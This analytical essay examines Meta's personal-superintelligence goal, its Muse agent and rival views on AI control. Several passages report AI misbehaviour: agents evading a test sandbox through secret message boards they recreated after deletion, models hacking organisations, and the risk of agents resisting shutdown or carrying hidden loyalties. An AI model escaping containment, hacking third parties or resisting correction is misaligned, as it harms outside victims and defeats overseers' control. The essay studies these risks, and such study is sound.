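# Personal superintelligence as a product goal: what an agent built around one user requires, and who controls it

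## What "personal superintelligence" means and what has been built so far

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for its goal of giving every person an AI agent that has more than human ability, knows the person's life and works for the person's own ends. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the goal in July 2025. Meta released its first product of this kind, an agent called Muse, in the US in September 2026 and in the European Union that December.

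Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human ability in essentially every field, including chemistry and negotiation as well as chess. Meta defined it just as broadly on its July 2025 earnings call, as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*. Zuckerberg told investors on the same call that it was probably still years off.

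Muse does not fit that definition. It books travel, sends email and buys things such as groceries, and Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), presents it as "a first step". Findings about Muse, a consumer product of late 2026, may not hold for an agent far more capable than its user. Some of the hardest questions about personal superintelligence, such as whether anyone could supervise such an agent, hardly arise with Muse.

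### Models, context windows and agents

Any such product is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. In the first and most general stage of training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting huge quantities of text. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and graded attempts to shape how the model behaves and what it does well, so that it answers questions politely, for example, or reliably completes a web form.

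Apart from what it learned in training, a model can only use what is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Developers measure the window's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the limit for Muse Spark, the first model in Meta's Muse series, as 262,000 tokens. That is roughly 200,000 English words, which is about the length of a couple of long novels and much less than ten years of one person's email.

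An agent is a model with tools. The Associated Press, in a report that ran as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), gave the example of an email from a coworker. A chatbot can help word the reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, read the email, work out what its user would want to say, and send the reply itself. The agent does this in a loop. The model outputs text specifying an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model then outputs the next action. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or needs something from the user.

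### From the letter to the launch

In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the open question was what to direct it towards, which he thought each person should decide according to their own values. He thought the most useful kind would be one "that knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them", and he expected glasses that see and hear what their wearer does to become people's main computers. He did not name a product or a date.

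In the letter, Zuckerberg contrasted his approach with that of others in the industry who, he wrote, believe in directing superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He did not name the companies he meant. OpenAI is the most likely candidate, since its 2018 charter defines its target as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the contrast is less clear than he suggested, because the same charter commits OpenAI to making the technology benefit everyone, and OpenAI had released a consumer agent, ChatGPT agent, thirteen days before the letter came out.

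By then Meta had already begun rebuilding its AI research around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Roya News' *Meta Launches New Artificial Intelligence Model Named "Muse Spark"* (2026) attributes the move to Zuckerberg's reported unhappiness with Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, which had fallen behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta had let anyone download the weights of the Llama models, but it did not release Muse Spark's. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and led on some health and image tests, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, which a personal agent depends on most.

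On Meta's first-quarter earnings call, Zuckerberg announced that the company was building a personal agent. He compared it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a following among technically minded users. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents*, he praised OpenClaw as a glimpse of what was possible but complained that it was "pretty rough" to set up, and said there were not many agents he "would want to give to my mother". So the product idea was mostly to offer a similar agent that was easier to use because the infrastructure was already set up.

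On 29 July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that within five years billions of people would each have a personal agent handling their finances, health, relationships and homes. *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this prediction alongside a 91% drop in Meta's quarterly free cash flow, to $784 million. A 6,500-word essay on 10 August promised everyone an agent that would work for them around the clock; critics called it fantastical. Meta released an updated model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September, and Muse itself on 8 September. According to Meta, the updated model is better at coding and agentic tasks.

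Zuckerberg later said that Muse had taken about eight months to go from a whiteboard to a finished product. Work therefore began around the start of 2026, some five months after the letter, so the company had set the goal before it looked for a product to meet it.

### What Muse does and what it costs

A user talks to Muse in a chat thread, in its own app or in WhatsApp, and can give it a name and an avatar. The agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta sets aside for that user in its cloud, with a browser the user can watch (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Because the work happens in the cloud, it continues after the user closes the app.

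Muse has built-in connections to some services, such as email and calendars. For others it uses a public API, the interface a service offers to outside software. Where neither exists, it can open the website and click through it like a person. Users choose how much access Muse has to each account, and Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something.

Meta lists tasks ranging from small errands to open-ended projects, such as booking a trip, filling in forms, getting a bill lowered, and adjusting a training plan when the rest of the week changes. Since November, the agent has also been able to phone restaurants, insurers and cable companies for paying users in the US. But many businesses hang up on AI callers, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026).

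Most of this is free. MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Muse Personal AI Agent in the US* lists two paid tiers, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. They differ mainly in their weekly token allowance, 500 million for Power and 3 billion for Maximum, by the figures Owen relays. An agent can use far more tokens than its 262,000-token context window holds, because it sends much of the same text through the model again at every step and a long task has many steps. Meta shows no advertising inside Muse and plans instead to charge merchants a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

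Muse is for adults only. It launched first in the US, then in Canada and the UK, and on 7 December 2026 in the EU, a launch announced in Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). Cost, law and language all affected the order of countries, and for now "everyone" is limited to the number of people Meta can afford to serve. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Muse was using a great deal of computing power and that he expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, according to the abridged Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

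### One request, step by step

Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a dinner party as an example, which, combined with other public information about the product, is enough to trace how a request moves through the system. Suppose a user writes that she wants to have seven friends over on Saturday and cook a pasta dish from a video she saved on Instagram.

The software around the model first has to put her message into the context window, along with relevant stored notes about her, including a remark from some weeks ago that one of the friends cannot eat nuts. The model uses these to write a plan: settle the menu, check the date, invite people, and buy the food. Muse begins the loop by opening the saved video and turning it into a list of ingredients. The sauce contains pine nuts, so the model proposes another. It checks her calendar, finds Saturday evening free, and drafts seven invitations.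 It then stops because it needs her approval to send messages.

She approves, closes the app and goes to work. Muse fills a basket at an online grocer and sends her the total. If she accepts it, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link, and Muse can pay them with a method she has saved in Link. For any other shop, Stripe issues a card number that works once and only for the approved purchase. Muse never has her real card details. When a friend replies that he is bringing his sister, Muse can adjust the quantities and ask whether to change the order.

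Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the first step. If the note about nuts is missing or out of date, or the software fails to retrieve it at the right moment, the dinner is dangerous for one guest even if every later step goes perfectly. The only remaining check is the user reading a shopping list on her phone. Selling a car "for more", which Meta also lists as something Muse can do, is a harder case. The agent needs the lowest price its owner would accept, and has to keep it from the buyer while bargaining. Meta gave no figures for how much more its users get.

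### How many people use it

On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, six weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that a quarter of them use it daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200. The translated transcript in Eastmoney words the daily figure more carefully, as about 25% on any given day, which is some 2.5 million people, though not the same 2.5 million each day. The transcript also shows that when Zuckerberg said Muse had beaten Threads, Meta's text-posting app, by more than two to one, he was comparing how many users kept coming back. He could not have meant sign-ups, since Threads passed 100 million in its first week.

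Outside figures support this. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, based on internal data, that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week around the start of October. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that 30% of US users were still using the app after seven days, and that Meta was spending 39% of its own advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September.

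Ten million people is a substantial audience for a new kind of product, but this one has been heavily advertised, and six weeks of data can't show how many people have come to rely on the agent and how many just tried it after seeing an advertisement. The audience is also equal to only about 0.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use at least one of Meta's apps on an average day.

### Other companies' agents

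Meta is one of several companies selling an agent to consumers, and the products are hard to tell apart on single tasks such as phone calls. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares their calling features. Google's Gemini already calls businesses for owners of certain Pixel phones in the US, who can read along and take over the call. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's AI business, calls businesses and also private individuals who have agreed to it. Anthropic's Claude can place calls through other companies' add-ons, and the startup Instinct also sells a calling service.

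Companies' stated goals differ more than their products do. Since May 2025, Google has described its goal as a "universal AI assistant", a single helper across all its services and devices. OpenAI's stated aim is still general AI that benefits all of humanity, with personal agents as one product along the way. Microsoft's wording is the closest to Meta's, though its emphasis differs the most. In November 2025 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, set the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems with deliberate limits on their autonomy. The intended uses included a companion for everyone, medicine and clean energy. Apple has promised something more modest, a version of its assistant Siri that uses what is on the user's phone and acts inside apps. It announced this in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025, and in January 2026 turned to Google's Gemini models to power it.

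Unlike all of these, OpenClaw is run by its users. It is free software that they install on their own computers, connect to whichever company's model they like, and reach through an ordinary messaging app. The agent's notes about its user are files on that user's disk. With Muse, Meta supplies the model, the machine and the memory, so setup takes a few minutes and Meta can change any of the three.

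## The case for giving everyone their own superintelligence

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, makes the fullest case for the goal. About two weeks earlier, he had published a shorter version in the Wall Street Journal. In it he wrote that the defining question was not whether superintelligence will exist "but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He told the journalist Alex Heath that Meta was close to having much stronger models and that he wanted people to know his values before those models arrived. He also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch, according to Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026).

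Zuckerberg was arguing against the view that powerful AI is so dangerous that only a few organisations should control it. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as champions of that view. This is a bit unfair to Anthropic. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also expressed discomfort with a handful of companies steering the technology.

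Part of Zuckerberg's essay is about prosperity. He thinks big advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and he alludes to the Wright brothers' bicycle shop and to Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. The transistor, by contrast, came out of the research arm of a telephone monopoly. The more distinctive part of the essay is about safety. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power", and most of Zuckerberg's policy proposals depend on that idea.

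### The argument in steps

Zuckerberg does not number his premises, but in its strongest form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI that surpasses people in every field is coming within years, so what matters is who will have it and what they will direct it towards. (Empirical: a forecast.)
2. People's values conflict, and no expert or machine can work out one best way for everyone to live. (Partly empirical, mostly a claim about ethics.)
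3. A single superintelligence would therefore have to put some people's values ahead of others', and could not be benevolent to everyone. (An inference from the conflict of values.)
4. When many people and institutions hold power, their competing interests check one another, and most people do better than when a few hold it. (Empirical: a claim about history.)
5. The same will be true of superintelligence. If everyone has it, people defending themselves will at least keep up with people trying to attack or dominate them. (Empirical, and so far untested.)
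6. A company can build agents that really pursue their users' goals, and can supply them to billions of people. (Empirical: partly engineering, partly economics.)

Therefore, superintelligence should be spread as widely as possible, with individuals directing it.

Conflicting values don't by themselves rule out a benevolent superintelligence. A single system could stay neutral on how people should live and only stop them from harming each other, which is roughly the aim of a liberal constitution. Deciding what counts as harm is also a value judgement, as Zuckerberg could reply, but his own plan requires the same judgement, because somebody has to set the legal and safety limits that Meta's agents would work within.

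His argument needs only a weaker version of this step. Whoever builds a single superintelligence may get its values wrong, and then nobody else has the power to correct it. If there are many systems, the others remain when one makes a mistake. This version assumes only that benevolence is hard to guarantee, not that it is impossible. It also fits the historical evidence he cites, that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not gone well.

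The most doubtful premise is that superintelligence will behave like earlier kinds of power. Voters, firms and courts check each other partly because none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Zuckerberg relies mainly on three thought experiments to argue that such checks would also work with AI.

### One lawyer or billions of them

If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits, and society would be worse off. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had one, justice would become fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

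This is his best example because a trial already has a judge, rules and two sides arguing over the same evidence. If both sides argue equally well, the merits should count for more. But that requires roughly equal lawyers, and giving everyone access to a lawyer doesn't ensure this. Muse's more expensive paid tier already comes with six times the weekly allowance of the cheaper one. If more computing power produces better legal arguments, the richer side keeps some of its advantage.

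If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could probably break into almost any technical system. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had one, every system would become more secure than it is today, because the superintelligences would find weaknesses and help fix them.

In computer security, attackers and defenders have different jobs, and no judge decides between them. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them and then get the repairs installed, even on old computers in small offices. But a developer can search for flaws before releasing a program, and one repair can protect everyone who uses it. So it isn't obvious which side gains more when both get the same tool.

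Zuckerberg offers some evidence that defenders have the advantage. He writes that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can inspect and repair it, and that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. He expects the question to be settled once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. That would help a great deal, but people have to get through the years before it happens. His essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). One break-in is weak evidence about which side will win in the long run, but it shows that the danger already exists while most code is still not verifiably secure.

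In the third thought experiment, a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, whereas if everyone had it, more people could create new things and the economy would be more dynamic. Equal access to superintelligence would do less to even the odds in business than in court, because companies also compete with capital, customers and data centres, which that access would not provide.

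Elsewhere in Meta's essay, Zuckerberg relies on a different idea of safety. He points out that people in a free society can own dangerous tools because the police and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, he adds, defenders will have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. This is a case for keeping one side stronger, not for making the sides equal as in the lawyer example. A society can want both equality between citizens and superior force for the state, as most democracies do. But it then needs a way to control the stronger side, which giving everyone the same agent does not provide.

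He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, and calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He wants governments to control physical materials and speed up approval of new treatments, while AI companies keep working to reduce the risk in their models. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases appear. Waiting for such cases is reasonable when a danger starts small, but much less so when the first serious case could be a pandemic.

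### Alignment to the person

Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend rather than harmful goals of its own. Zuckerberg thinks most AI companies use alignment to enforce a central set of values. He says one leading model, which he does not name, refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Under Meta's definition, an agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within "important legal and safety boundaries".

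The school letter supports his case because the request was legal, reasonable people disagree about testing, and few would want their own assistant to veto the letter. But a supplier's income can come between an agent and its user, just as its opinions can. A company could respect all its users' opinions about education and still steer their purchases. PPC Land found that the word "advertising" never appears in the essay, although advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for most of the computing the essay describes.

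The new definition also does not solve the technical problem. It settles that the agent should pursue the user's goals rather than the company's, but developers still need a method that reliably makes a very capable system pursue either set of goals.

Zuckerberg argues that the market will force companies to align agents with their users' interests. People won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so billions will adopt personal agents only if the agents serve them. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, the industry "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Zuckerberg (2026) added in a post on X on 15 September that legal liability gives companies a second reason to prevent harm, and that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

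The incentive is real, and the delay is some evidence of it. A user whose agent books the wrong flight will complain or leave. But users can punish only the failures they notice, and many will never learn that their agent could have got a better price. A superintelligent agent might also behave well only while someone could catch it misbehaving. And people use products they have good reason to distrust. Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million users, as Osmonbekov recalls, yet billions of people still use Meta's apps every day. Mass adoption would therefore show that agents are useful, but not that anyone had solved alignment.

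### Invention against automation

Zuckerberg says AI can affect work through automation, which does existing jobs with fewer people, and invention, which gives people new things to make and sell. He predicts that invention will matter more and that employment will rise over time. He thinks automation need not advance faster than people's own abilities. If those abilities grow at least as fast, people can take up new kinds of work before their current jobs change.

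His best argument for this is about compute, the processing capacity that AI runs on. Compute is finite however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If compute can be used to invent an enormously valuable drug, using it to replace a bookkeeper would be wasteful.

Comparative advantage gives a reason to expect that people will still have work, but it is a much weaker guide to what that work will pay. The bookkeeper is safe only while the compute needed to replace her costs more than her wages, and an efficiency gain like the tenfold one Zuckerberg expects for Muse would cut that cost sharply.

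Invention and automation are also hard to separate. One of the future jobs Zuckerberg describes is running a one-person studio that designs custom toys, furniture or clothes. The owner is an inventor, but the agent that handles her accounts and customer email is doing work she might once have hired someone to do. Zuckerberg accepts that companies may shrink and expects there to be more of them. Whether enough new companies will appear to make up for the smaller payrolls is an empirical question. He writes that "recent statistics" suggest people's abilities could keep pace with automation, but he doesn't identify them.

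He also writes that 90% of people were farmers before the industrial revolution, and that technology freed most of them to do other things. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed. But that shift took generations, and he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. He concedes that adapting will be hard, and hopes that agents will make it easier by teaching people new skills.

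### What Meta promises and what it asks for

Meta promises free versions for billions of people, with an auction to set the price of extra compute. It also promises "a fully private mode" in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. Muse launched with a free tier, so Meta has at least begun to keep the first promise.

Zuckerberg also promised to resume releasing "some" open-source models. On the day the essay was published, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop, and said a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to learn from the larger Muse Spark. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests commercial and political motives,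 since Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and openness would set the company apart.

Open weights are the most literal way to distribute AI, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its maker later decides, so the word "some" matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. She adds that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones, which removes one legal reason for opening them.

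Zuckerberg also wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone when a model is safe to release, and promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) had already made a committee responsible for helping the board oversee AI development, but approving the criteria is a stronger power. However, Zuckerberg's special shares give him enough votes to effectively choose the board, as Heath points out, so the directors who judge his releases depend on him for their seats. Heath thinks the real test will be whether the new committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest.

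Most of the requests to government are about speed. Zuckerberg proposes that leading AI companies give the US government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model came out, without delaying its release. He argues that a rule delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, since rivals copy innovations within months. He allows for exceptions when American companies are further ahead and extra time would make a release safer.

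The checkpoint idea is sensible as far as it goes, because hardening a power grid takes time and checkpoints would let the government start earlier. That may still not be early enough, since a half-trained model can lack abilities that the finished one has, and some repairs will take longer than the remaining training. Meta's own conduct also suggests that delay can be worthwhile, since by Zuckerberg's account it delayed Muse for several months. He would probably say that a company choosing to wait is different from a government making every company wait, which is true, but a voluntary delay restrains only the companies that are already careful.

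### Support from outside Meta

Several writers with no connection to Muse share the fear of concentrated power, and some explain it better than Zuckerberg does. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that even a despot has limited attention and needs other people's cooperation. Some places have always been too remote to watch closely, and soldiers might refuse an order. AI could remove both limits, and robot armies would not refuse orders. Buterin notes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar tools would let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

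His remedy, called d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not depend on a central authority, such as vaccines and secure software. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He had also asked his Twitter followers whether they would prefer a single group to monopolise highly advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. Most chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and the respondents were not very typical of the public. The results don't fully support either side of this debate, since respondents rejected monopoly, as Zuckerberg does, but chose the delay he opposes. The polls did not offer wide release as an option.

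Buterin has since come closer to the idea of a personal agent. In 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company loses control of its AI, which eventually kills almost everyone. He wanted individuals to have "locally-running AI that is explicitly loyal to them" (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI, but points out that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there would be no loyal agents to hand out. Meta's definition of alignment leaves the same technical problem open.

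Buterin accepts the danger Zuckerberg describes but does not endorse the rest of Meta's programme. He doubts that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be stable, and he wants people's AI to run on their own devices, whereas Muse runs in Meta's cloud. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) again argues for spreading AI's power across society, but he also proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy and build AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, according to a summary by Coinlive.

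In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that senior officials in a government or an AI project could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in persuasion, strategy and hacking, and use them to take power. Their warning supports Zuckerberg's view that the most dangerous course is for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. It fits his checkpoint proposal less well, because that proposal would give officials the strongest models before anyone else could check how they used them.

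The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose are also narrower than a superintelligence for everyone. They want AI projects to share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent providers. A legislature and an opposition party with good AI might restrain a president about as well as a billion personal agents would, at far lower cost. They also call for audits to find secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve someone other than the person it appears to serve. If a supplier's agents had such a loyalty, giving one to everyone would concentrate power faster than not distributing them at all.

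## Two opposing cases: limit what is built, or let users own their agents

Critics of Meta's plan mostly want something other than the two options Zuckerberg presents, superintelligence for a few institutions or for everyone. Some think nobody should build such a system before people know how to control it. Others would be glad for everyone to have a powerful agent, as long as a company like Meta doesn't run it. Several of the remedies the two camps propose work against each other.

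### Control before distribution

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. While one family has all the dragons, it rules by brute force. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war. No one in the story proposes giving everyone a dragon to make people safer. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees with Zuckerberg that concentrated AI power is frightening. But he objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the systems, when the companies building them can't reliably control them.

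The comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show, since a dragon can't patch software or design a vaccine. The incidents Newton cites are better evidence. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated in a test environment, set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out, and made new ones after OpenAI deleted them. An internal OpenAI agent also attacked Hugging Face. Newton adds that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked people and organisations during routine cybersecurity tests.

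These were powerful models working on hacking tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether Muse can safely shop for a user. But the developers owned the hardware and could read the logs, and they still failed to contain their own models. An ordinary user would have far fewer ways to contain an agent.

In theory, control should also get harder as agents become more capable, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has plenty of money and computing power. A capable agent might therefore resist being shut down even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, treat it as the central danger of increasingly capable models. They propose training models whose single overriding goal is to stay correctable by particular people,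 but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't offer a finished method.

Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is that agents will check one another because their owners have competing interests. That works only if each agent does what its owner wants. If the agents have goals of their own, distributing them gives the owners no extra power, however many owners there are.

Newton also asks what Zuckerberg would do about a harm that leaves no chance to learn from it. A catastrophic cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could be such a harm, and a plan to adjust as harmful cases appear does not address either.

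People inside the industry share some of this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development and strengthen oversight. Newton notes that the signers included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

### Tools in place of agents

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to go further. He told the Associated Press (Chan and Ortutay) that he wanted a pause on advanced AI development, and asked what makes Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He thinks Meta's path leads to people being replaced, and that "controllable AI tools"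 could deliver the scientific breakthroughs without replacing them.

His institute had organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They included the highly influential AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

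The statement would restrict less than Aguirre's pause. Muse is far from superintelligence, so Meta could keep selling it under the prohibition and could improve it for some time. A pause on advanced AI would probably stop Meta from training the next model for Muse.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre explains what he means by a tool by separating three properties of an AI system: how autonomously it acts, how many kinds of task it covers and how well it does them. He thinks people can manage a system that is strong in one or two of these. For example, a program may predict protein shapes better than any chemist but can do nothing else, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. In his view, the danger comes from combining all three at a high level. Potham and Harms connect his essay with tool-like models that have no goals of their own.

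Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence combines all three almost by definition. It would work around the clock, handle everything from health to hobbies, and do all of it better than a person could. Under Aguirre's approach, a user might have a superb medical adviser that only answers questions and a separate program that can only make bookings. She would have to carry information from one to the other herself and decide what to do with it.

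That is a real loss, and many people would pay to avoid it, which makes the approach hard to enforce. Plenty of programmers can write the software that turns a capable general model into an agent, so restricting which products companies may sell would not be enough. Governments would have to limit the models themselves, which is why Aguirre's essay proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run them.

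### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft wants to build superintelligence and restrict what it can do. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that have limited autonomy and mostly keep to particular domains. Suleyman, the company's AI chief, promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025).

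On 14 September 2026, six days after Meta launched Muse, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and gave the public six weeks to comment. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the draft is 37 pages long and its main aim is to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Microsoft expects AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and it calls containing, controlling and aligning such a force "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for slower development at the time, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

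The rules are quite specific. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, lists the main ones:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not hide records of its actions from human auditors.
- Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it without new permission.
- A model should have only the access to a system that it needs.
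- Text from a website, a file or another AI system carries no authority by default, so a model should not obey instructions it finds there.
- If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

Suppose a user asks her agent to keep looking for cheaper car insurance. Under these rules, she and the agent would first agree when the search ends, perhaps after a month. The agent would have to forgo a lower quote if getting it meant breaking into an insurer's system. If she told it to stop early, it would, even if it had calculated that continuing would save her money. Most users would want all of this. Meta could adopt nearly all of these rules for Muse without giving up the idea of a personal agent.

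The order of authority is more contentious. The code comes first, then the operator (the organisation that builds a product on the model), and then the user. When Microsoft builds the product itself, it holds both positions above the user. Zuckerberg dislikes something close to this in other companies' idea of alignment, though his own agents would also put a company's "legal and safety boundaries" above the user's wishes.

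It is hard to say how much the code will achieve. Microsoft does not yet use it in training, but plans a revised version to guide the models it develops from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft describes it as a guiding aim, not a guarantee of how its models behave today. Hennis thinks the code is useful to buyers where its rules are precise enough to test, such as the ban on hiding records. That is fair, but writing a rule that a model must accept shutdown is much easier than training a very capable model to always follow it.

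### Meta's answer on control

Zuckerberg says more about losing control than Newton acknowledges. In Meta's essay, he says the "ultimate question" is how humanity will keep power over AI itself. His answer is again a balance of power, this time with several leading labs whose models have different values.

This is a good answer if the systems fail independently. But billions of agents from one supplier would run on one model, or on a few closely related ones, and a flaw from training would be in all of them. Several labs with different models would help more, and that part of his plan doesn't require anyone to have a personal agent.

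He also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, then uses its greater ability to improve itself again. He imagines such a system learning to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and accepts that it could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build so much computing capacity that they can devote enough of it to self-improvement to stay competitive and still use the "significant majority" for people's own goals.

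This looks doubtful given his own figure. Suppose the self-improving system gets 10% of the computing power and becomes 100 times as efficient, while everyone else's agents stay as they were. It then has 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of effective intelligence against their 90, or about 92% of the total. Even with 1% of the computing power, it would have slightly more than half. So a majority of the hardware protects people only if the improvements reach their agents quickly. Zuckerberg could reply that the labs would pass them on, since better agents are what they sell. To do that, the labs would have to know what the system had discovered and be able to extract it, which requires the control that Newton and Aguirre doubt they have.

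Zuckerberg and Aguirre disagree most about AI systems that direct their own goals, which Aguirre would not let anyone build. Zuckerberg writes that letting a system do this "is not inherently harmful by itself", as long as people hold more power overall. He would have labs watch such a system and coordinate if they saw signs of harm.

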